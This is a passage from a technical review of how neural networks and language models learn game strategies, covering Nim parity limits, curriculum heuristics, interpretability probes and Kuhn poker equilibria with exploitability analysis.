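They also report how often the value network correctly said whether a position was won or lost: about 90% of the time with five piles, just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. These scores shouldn't be judged against a 50% baseline, because most positions are won. On the five-pile board, for any sizes of the first four piles, exactly one size of the fifth makes the exclusive-or zero, so 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost, or 10%. If the test positions were a uniform sample, a network that called every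 position won would score 90% on this board and over 92% on the larger ones. The trained network did about as well as this with five piles and far worse with six and seven. The policy results are better evidence that learning broke down, because they can be compared with a random player.

Self-play makes parity, which is already hard to learn, even harder. It labels each position by who went on to win the game, so when a player blunders in a winning position and loses, the network is trained to treat that position as lost. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce parity learning to random guessing. A poor value network misdirects the search, which then produces poor training targets for the policy.

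#### Winning from the start without knowing the rule

The seven-pile network still became better at beating earlier versions of itself for several hundred rounds of training, so its win rate was misleading. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a champion, who can get the best result from the starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in every position.

One example is a Nim board with one pile of 2 and a hundred piles of 1. The first player wins by taking both objects from the larger pile, after which every remaining move is forced. A network can become champion on this board by memorising that one move. To become an expert, it must also handle positions where the pile of 2 remains but some of the other piles are gone. The right move then depends on whether the number of remaining single objects is odd or even. A researcher might therefore find no parity circuit in the champion,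 since it can win without one.

Zhou and Riis also found the problem in an older Leela network. They used a chess position in which the pawn moves on one side of the board imitate a small game of Nim. The policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. The value head, applied after each move, scored the winning move higher (90.3% against 18.4%). A later Leela network's value head did much the same in the puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong. The pawn position is a single constructed example, so it doesn't show how often parity matters in ordinary chess.

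### What circuit depth can explain

Zhou and Riis describe the difficulty as an inherent limitation of neural networks. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) makes a narrower and more defensible claim about AC⁰ circuits. These are circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in which the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and the number of gates grows only polynomially. A classic theorem shows that they cannot compute parity.

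Riis considers Nim positions with one pile of 2 and any number of piles of 1. The first player can always win, but only by taking one or both objects from the pile of 2 so that an even number of piles of 1 remains. With piles of 2, 1 and 1, the winning move takes both objects. With piles of 2, 1, 1 and 1, it takes one. Choosing the right move is therefore the same problem as computing parity, which no AC⁰ circuit can do on boards of every size.

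The theorem applies only to neural networks that fit the AC⁰ model. Riis proves that they do if their signals are all on or off and their weights and thresholds stay within a fixed range as the board grows. A fixed number of active inputs can then switch a unit on, so each unit in effect checks small groups of inputs. Networks whose thresholds can grow with the input can compute parity, and Riis states that the result doesn't cover ordinary trained networks. It also doesn't apply to a board of one fixed size.

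#### Showing the network the previous position

A player who has just left the exclusive-or of the piles at zero doesn't need to recompute it after the opponent moves. Suppose the piles are 3, 5 and 6, whose exclusive-or is zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4, a change of 5 ⊕ 4 = 1. The player can restore zero by changing another pile by the same exclusive-or, such as reducing the 3 to 2, since 3 ⊕ 2 = 1. This only requires comparing the two positions, finding the pile that changed and matching the change, which an AC⁰ circuit can do.

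Riis tested the idea with small networks on boards of 20 piles, each with up to 15 objects. The networks learned from a million positions with perfect labels, so noisy self-play was not a factor. A network that saw only the current position made a winning move about 8% of the time. A random legal player would manage roughly 7% if the piles are evenly distributed (about 10 winning moves out of 150), so it had learned very little. A network of the same design that also saw the previous position did far better:

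| Passes through the training data | Winning moves on test positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% |
| 23 | 53.8% |
| 45 | 87.6% |
| 67 | 98.9% |
| 178 | 99.998% |

With the extra input, the network can read the current exclusive-or from one pile, and it doesn't learn to compute the exclusive-or of a whole board. This works because the previous position always has an exclusive-or of zero in this experiment, so the opponent's change equals the current exclusive-or. The same method would fail on an unfamiliar starting position. Riis also reports only one training run for each network.

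A network can also get around the limit by taking more steps. Riis describes a network that reads one pile at a time and updates a running exclusive-or, with only a simple calculation at each step. A language model that writes out its working could in principle do the same, so results for networks that must answer in a single pass are a poor guide to what models that reason in text can learn.

### Heuristics as coarser versions of the rule

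A network that does not play perfectly may still have learned part of the optimal rule. *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics* (Villani, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models that play Nim described in words. The optimal strategy depends on a remainder, and the natural shortcuts are coarser versions of that remainder. During training, performance can stall at the level one of these shortcuts would give.

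The simplest case is the one-pile game with moves of up to three objects, where a winning move takes the remainder after dividing the pile by four. Suppose a network has learned only whether the pile is odd or even. An even pile has a remainder of 0 or 2, and an odd pile has a remainder of 1 or 3. If all four remainders are equally common, the network has to guess between two of them and is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a network that has learned nothing. A network that learns odd and even before the full rule should therefore stay near 50% accuracy for a while before improving.

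In mathematical terms, the sets {0, 2} and {1, 3} are cosets, which are equal-sized groups of remainders that the coarser rule treats as the same. In general, if the full rule uses remainders modulo $m$, and the network has learned the remainder modulo some divisor $d$ of $m$, it will be right with probability $d/m$. This predicts different plateaus for different versions of the game:

| Most objects a player may take | Full rule | Coarser rule | Expected accuracy | Guessing |
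|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | modulo 4 | modulo 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | modulo 6 | modulo 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | modulo 6 | modulo 3 | 50% | 17% |
| 7 | modulo 8 | modulo 4 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 | modulo 5 | none | – | 20% |

Five is prime, so its rule has no coarser version of this kind. A plateau in that game would need a different explanation.

The expected accuracy also depends on which positions the researcher scores. If the researcher leaves out lost positions and counts only winning moves as correct, the odd-or-even network does better. It can always take two from an even pile, which is right whenever the position can be won. On an odd pile it has to guess between one and three. Its accuracy is then (½ + 1 + ½)/3, or about 67%, compared with 33% for a random player. The same heuristic can therefore produce a plateau at 50% or 67%, depending on the scoring.

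An accuracy of 50% is not enough to identify the heuristic, because a network that had memorised a third of the piles and guessed on the rest would score the same (⅓ + ⅔ × ¼ = ½). The types of mistake distinguish the two networks, because an odd-or-even network confuses 1 with 3 and 0 with 2 but never 1 with 2, while the memorising network makes every kind of mistake.

Riis did this kind of check on the plateau at 53.8% in the table above. At that point, the network got the first three binary digits of the required change right in 99.998% of test positions. All but two of its 46,206 mistakes were wrong only in the last digit. It had in effect learned which pairs of values to treat alike, such as 6 and 7, but not how to choose within a pair. Riis cautions that this describes the network's output and doesn't show how the network computes it, or why it learned the last digit last.

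A coarse rule can also score well. In another of Riis's experiments, a classifier judged positions using only the last binary digit of the exclusive-or. Of the 15 non-zero values that four digits can take, 8 are odd, so it recognised just over half of the won positions. It also got every lost position right, which gave it 76.8% on a balanced test. Someone who saw only that score might think the classifier had learned most of the strategy, even though it used only one of the four digits.

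#### Choosing which heuristic a network learns

Villani and colleagues found that the order of the training material can lead a network to learn an intermediate heuristic or help it avoid one. For example, one could first train a network on a game in which players may take only one object, so that the winner depends only on whether the number of objects is odd or even, and then switch to the game in which they may take up to three. The network would start the harder game with a rule that already gets half the remainders right, and it might be slow to unlearn that rule.

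The heuristics a network learns depend partly on its training schedule. Two networks with the same design could learn different strategies for the same game if they saw the examples in a different order. Researchers who find a rule of thumb in one trained network therefore can't assume that the network's design made it inevitable. Nagar and Tan's models played better after learning legal moves first, which shows that the order can matter in tic-tac-toe too.

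### Looking for the coarse rule inside a network

Of these studies, only Nagar and Tan's examines the inside of a network. Villani and colleagues infer the heuristics from performance during training, Zhou and Riis compare outputs with the known best moves, and Riis combines a theorem about circuits with an analysis of the network's mistakes. Behaviour is good evidence of which distinctions affect the output. But Leela sometimes finds a move in its middle layers that the full network doesn't play, and a Nim network could likewise compute the full remainder without using it.

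Patching could test this in the one-pile game. Piles of 9 and 11 are both odd but have remainders of 1 and 3, while a pile of 10 has a remainder of 2. A researcher would run the network on a pile of 9 and replace the activations that seem to encode the remainder with those from a pile of 10 or 11.

| Activations copied into the run on 9 | Network with only odd and even | Network with the full remainder |
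|---|---|---|
| From 11 | no systematic change | prediction moves from 1 to 3 |
| From 10 | prediction moves to 0 or 2 | prediction moves from 1 to 2 |

The comparison would be most useful on two checkpoints of the same network, one from the plateau and one from after it. If copying from 11 already has an effect in early layers during the plateau, the network has computed the remainder but its later layers don't yet use it. If copying has no effect anywhere, the full rule probably came later.

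Networks trained this way would also help test interpretability tools. If a curriculum reliably implanted the odd-or-even rule, researchers would know the networks' strategy in advance, at least at the level of behaviour, and the weights would come from ordinary training, unlike those of the hand-built networks. A tool that reported a general algorithm in such a network would be wrong.

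## Games with hidden cards and mixed strategies

In tic-tac-toe, Nim and chess, both players see the whole position, so a researcher can mark each move right or wrong. In poker, players hold cards that their opponents can't see, and the best strategy may be to bet a weak hand a third of the time. Neither betting nor checking is then a mistake on any single hand, so the researcher has to compare the network's action probabilities with those of an optimal player.

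### Equilibrium and indifference

A pure strategy always makes the same choice in the same situation, while a mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better on average by changing only their own strategy. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *NfgTransformer*, measure the distance from equilibrium as the most that any player could gain by switching:

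$$\delta(\sigma) = \max_p \max_{a'} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\big[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the players' strategies, $G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff, $a$ is the actions the players draw from $\sigma$, and $a_{-p}$ is the other players' actions. This gap is zero at an equilibrium.

When one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the first player the same average result, $V^*$. The exploitability of a strategy $\mu$ is how far below $V^*$ an opponent who knows $\mu$ can push that result:

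$$\text{exploitability}(\mu) = V^* - \min_{\nu} V(\mu, \nu)$$

where $V(\mu,\nu)$ is the first player's average result against opponent strategy $\nu$.

A player has a reason to mix two actions only if both give the same average result. Each player's probabilities therefore have to make the *other* player indifferent, which leads to a surprising prediction. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested it with a game in which Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns $k$ for Top and Left, 2 for Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 2 in the two cases where Row earns 1, and 1 in the others. If Column plays Left with probability $p$, Row is indifferent when

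$$kp + (1-p) = p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1/k$$

Raising Row's prize $k$ therefore changes how Column should play, but Row should still choose Top half the time. With $k = 8$ and reasoning switched on, the six language models that Foster tested instead chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as Row. In an earlier experiment, 96% of human subjects also chose Top.

### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

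Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) describes the traditional game as having three cards, one card per player and a single betting round. In the standard version, the cards are a jack, a queen and a king, and each player puts in one chip. The first player either bets another chip or checks. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player either checks, which ends the betting, or bets, and the first player then calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

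Suppose the first player bets a jack with probability $b$ and a king with probability $k$, and always checks a queen. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses one chip by folding. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, and the two cards are equally likely before the bet. The second player is indifferent when

$$\frac{2b - 2k}{b + k} = -1, \quad \text{so} \quad k = 3b$$

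So the first player should bet the king three times as often as the jack. Since $k$ can't exceed 1, the jack's betting probability is at most one third.

The same reasoning gives the second player's calling rate, $c$, with a queen. The first player loses one chip by checking a jack. Betting it loses two chips to a king, which always calls. Against a queen, it wins one chip if the queen folds and loses two if the queen calls. The first player is indifferent when

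$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 3c) = -1, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If the first player checks with a queen and then faces a bet, they should call with probability $b + \tfrac{1}{3}$. Every $b$ from zero to one third gives an equilibrium in which the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

The table shows how three networks do as first player against an opponent who knows their strategy. All three always bet the king and call with the queen two thirds of the time, but they differ in how often they bluff with the jack.

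| Network bets the jack | Opponent's best play with a queen | Network's average result | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | always fold to a bet | −2/18 | 1/18 |
| One third of the time | call or fold | −1/18 | 0 |
| Always | always call | −5/18 | 4/18 |

Over 1,000 hands, the network that always bluffs loses about 222 more chips than it should, and the network that never bluffs loses about 56 more than it should.

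Either flaw would show up only against an opponent that adapts to the network. An equilibrium opponent makes betting and checking the jack equally good for the first player, so all three networks would lose the same 1/18 per hand. Value loss, which works well in chess endgames, is zero here for any bluffing rate.

Never betting the jack is not necessarily a mistake either. A first player who starts by checking every card, and calls with the queen one third of the time, also plays an equilibrium. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) explains that a player who bets only strong hands is exploitable. The mistake is betting the king while never betting the jack, so a researcher has to measure the frequencies together.

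### Correct frequencies can still be predictable

A model's average action frequencies can match the equilibrium even when its play is easy to predict. In Foster's game with $k = 2$, the language model Gemma 4 chose Top half the time when playing as Row, which is the equilibrium frequency. But in all 1,440 replies it chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and the average was one half only because Foster varied the order.

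*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports a similar problem in 50-round games of matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The larger models came close to the equilibrium's 50/50 split by alternating between the two actions. In some runs without random sampling, one player won every round even though both players chose each action exactly half the time.

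To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster split each prompt's replies at random into two halves, used one half to choose the opponent's best response, and scored that response on the other. This keeps chance patterns in the replies from inflating the estimate. Even when the models could request random numbers, the opponent's estimated gain was about 4% to 14% above the equilibrium payoff for four of the six models.

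A policy head solves part of this problem because a program can sample from the transformer's move probabilities, but those probabilities may still be wrong.

### What a poker transformer represents

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 87 million parameters on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The simulated players combined estimates of their winning chances with rules of thumb. Each had a randomly chosen style, including how often it bluffed, and did not adapt to the others. The transformer learned to fill in missing parts of the written records, so it is one of the networks that imitate players. Its training did not reward equilibrium play.

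The researchers probed for hand rank and equity. Hand rank, such as a pair or three of a kind, depends only on the player's cards and the shared cards on the table. Equity is the player's chance of winning, which also depends on cards the player can't see.

| Quantity | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand rank | linear | about 80% accuracy |
| Hand rank | two-layer network | about 98% accuracy |
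| Equity | two-layer network | correlation of 0.59 |

The hand-rank result covers only the more common hands, because the data contained too few straights and flushes. It is also unclear to what extent the stronger probe computes hand rank itself rather than reading it from the transformer's activations. The probe was highly accurate on the earliest layers, where information about the individual cards may still be easy to recover, and Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained transformer.

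The evidence for a belief about winning chances is weaker. If 0.59 is an ordinary correlation coefficient, the probe explains about 35% of the variation in equity. The result also doesn't fit the paper's own theory very well. A player's belief can be written as a probability for each possible set of hidden cards, and the chance of any later event is a weighted sum of these probabilities. If the transformer stores the belief in a simple linear form, a linear probe should be able to read equity, but Kamel and colleagues report only a nonlinear probe.

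They also don't specify whether their equity labels take the opponents' bets into account. If the labels depend only on the visible cards, predicting them doesn't require inferring what the opponents hold. *IRumAI* (2026) uses a better baseline for this, simple card counting. It describes a linear probe that predicts the opponent's hand from the activations of a network that plays rummy. The probe's 13 most likely cards included 47.2% of the opponent's actual cards, 9.9 percentage points more than card counting achieved. The network must therefore have picked up some information from how the opponent played.

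Neither result shows that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Kamel and colleagues mention edits along the probe directions as part of their approach but report no results from such edits.

### Changing what a model believes about a hidden card

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) intervened on general language models that had no special training on the game. Three copies of a model played a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to 20 cards and three betting rounds. Linear probes identified an opponent's card more accurately than guessing or asking the model directly.

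The researchers then steered the model's activations towards a stronger opposing card and checked whether its choices moved closer to those it makes when the opponent holds such a card. For gpt-oss-20B, one of the three models, this happened only about half the time, which is chance level. In simple repeated games, where they steered the model's belief about the opponent's strategy, its choices shifted as expected in about 70% of trials.

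The poker test may be too strict. An opponent with a stronger card also bets differently, so the comparison changes the visible history as well as the hidden card, whereas steering changes only the activations. A more direct test would keep the history fixed and check whether the model folds more often as the steering gets stronger.

Sobotka and colleagues also trained probes to predict the mixed equilibrium of small games from a model's activations before the first move. The probes did much better than guessing, while a linear model that saw only the raw payoffs stayed near chance, so the language models seem to compute something related to the equilibrium. But the researchers didn't steer the models along the direction the probes found, so it is not known whether that direction affects play.

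Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in Llama-3-8B with a much stronger effect, but in the prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is pure because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Setting the activations' component along this direction to different values moved the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.925. Steering along the same direction had no reliable effect in matching pennies, where the equilibrium is mixed.

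They also removed the five attention heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, this changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.041, compared with 0.220 when they removed every head in one layer. The logit lens had shown a late rise towards cooperation, but this disappeared when they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. The mechanism seems to respond to those words rather than to the payoffs, so it is not a circuit for equilibrium play.

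### Attention in a network that solves payoff tables

Liu and colleagues' NfgTransformer is closer to an equilibrium solver. It receives the full table of payoffs for a game in which everyone moves at once, and outputs a mixed strategy for each player. Training directly minimises the gap $\delta$ defined above. The network starts with identical vectors for all actions and refines them over several blocks of attention layers. In two-player games with 16 actions each, the average gap was about 0.21 for versions with two blocks and about 0.03 for versions with eight.

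To see how the network finds an equilibrium, Liu and colleagues trained a simplified version with one attention head per layer on 22 types of game. In their detailed example, two firms compete on price. In the first block, each action attends equally to all of the other player's actions. In the second, each action attends to the other player's best response to it. Over the last few blocks, the pattern settles, with every action attending to the other player's equilibrium action. The network's answer in this game is a pure equilibrium with a gap near zero.

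The network also solved an example with a mixed equilibrium. It performed worst on a type of game called CovariantGame, and in one failed example its attention never stabilized.

This looks like a method that repeatedly works out best responses until they stop changing. But Liu and colleagues observed the attention patterns without changing them, so attention could instead settle because the network has already found the answer by other means. Redirecting the late attention to a different action and recomputing the gap would help distinguish the two explanations.

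*Transformers as Game Players* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can carry out known algorithms for approximating an equilibrium from a record of past play. The proof relies on specially constructed weights, so it does not show that trained networks use these algorithms.

### What a full test would need

To test a circuit convincingly, a researcher would predict how removing it changes the betting frequencies, then measure exploitability before and after the removal. Suppose a transformer plays the Kuhn equilibrium in the middle row of the earlier table, and the researcher thinks one circuit produces its bluffs. If that is right, removing the circuit should stop the network from betting with the jack but leave its other choices unchanged.

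| Effect of the removal | Jack bets | King bets | Queen calls | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Stops the bluffs only | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/18 |
| Halves all opening bets | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/36 |

In the last row, the circuit controls betting in general rather than bluffing specifically. The ratio of king bets to jack bets is still three to one, but the network is exploitable because it now calls too often with the queen. A researcher who measured only the jack's betting rate would see it fall in both cases and might wrongly conclude that the circuit was specific to bluffs. This test also needs the usual comparison with random parts of the network.

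The researcher also has to work out the opponent's best response again after the removal, because an opponent who kept playing the original equilibrium would win no more than before in any row of this table. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that in longer games a changed action alters the history that later decisions depend on, so the researcher should let the players continue from there instead of measuring a single output.

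An exact best response is easy to compute in Kuhn poker but impractical in full Texas hold'em. In hold'em, a researcher could train an opponent against the network, but the opponent's winnings would give only a lower bound on the network's exploitability. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a transformer that might suit work on strategy circuits, with one output for its own action and another that predicts the opponent's action. Removing the parts that matter for the prediction would show whether the network's own play also depends on them.

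None of these studies changed a model's internal activations and then measured the effect on its exploitability. Sobotka and colleagues, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, changed activations but measured only the effect on their models' choices. Liu and colleagues measured the equilibrium gap without intervening, and Kamel and colleagues did neither. A small transformer trained to play Kuhn poker near equilibrium would be a good place to start, because researchers could calculate its exploitability exactly after every ablation.
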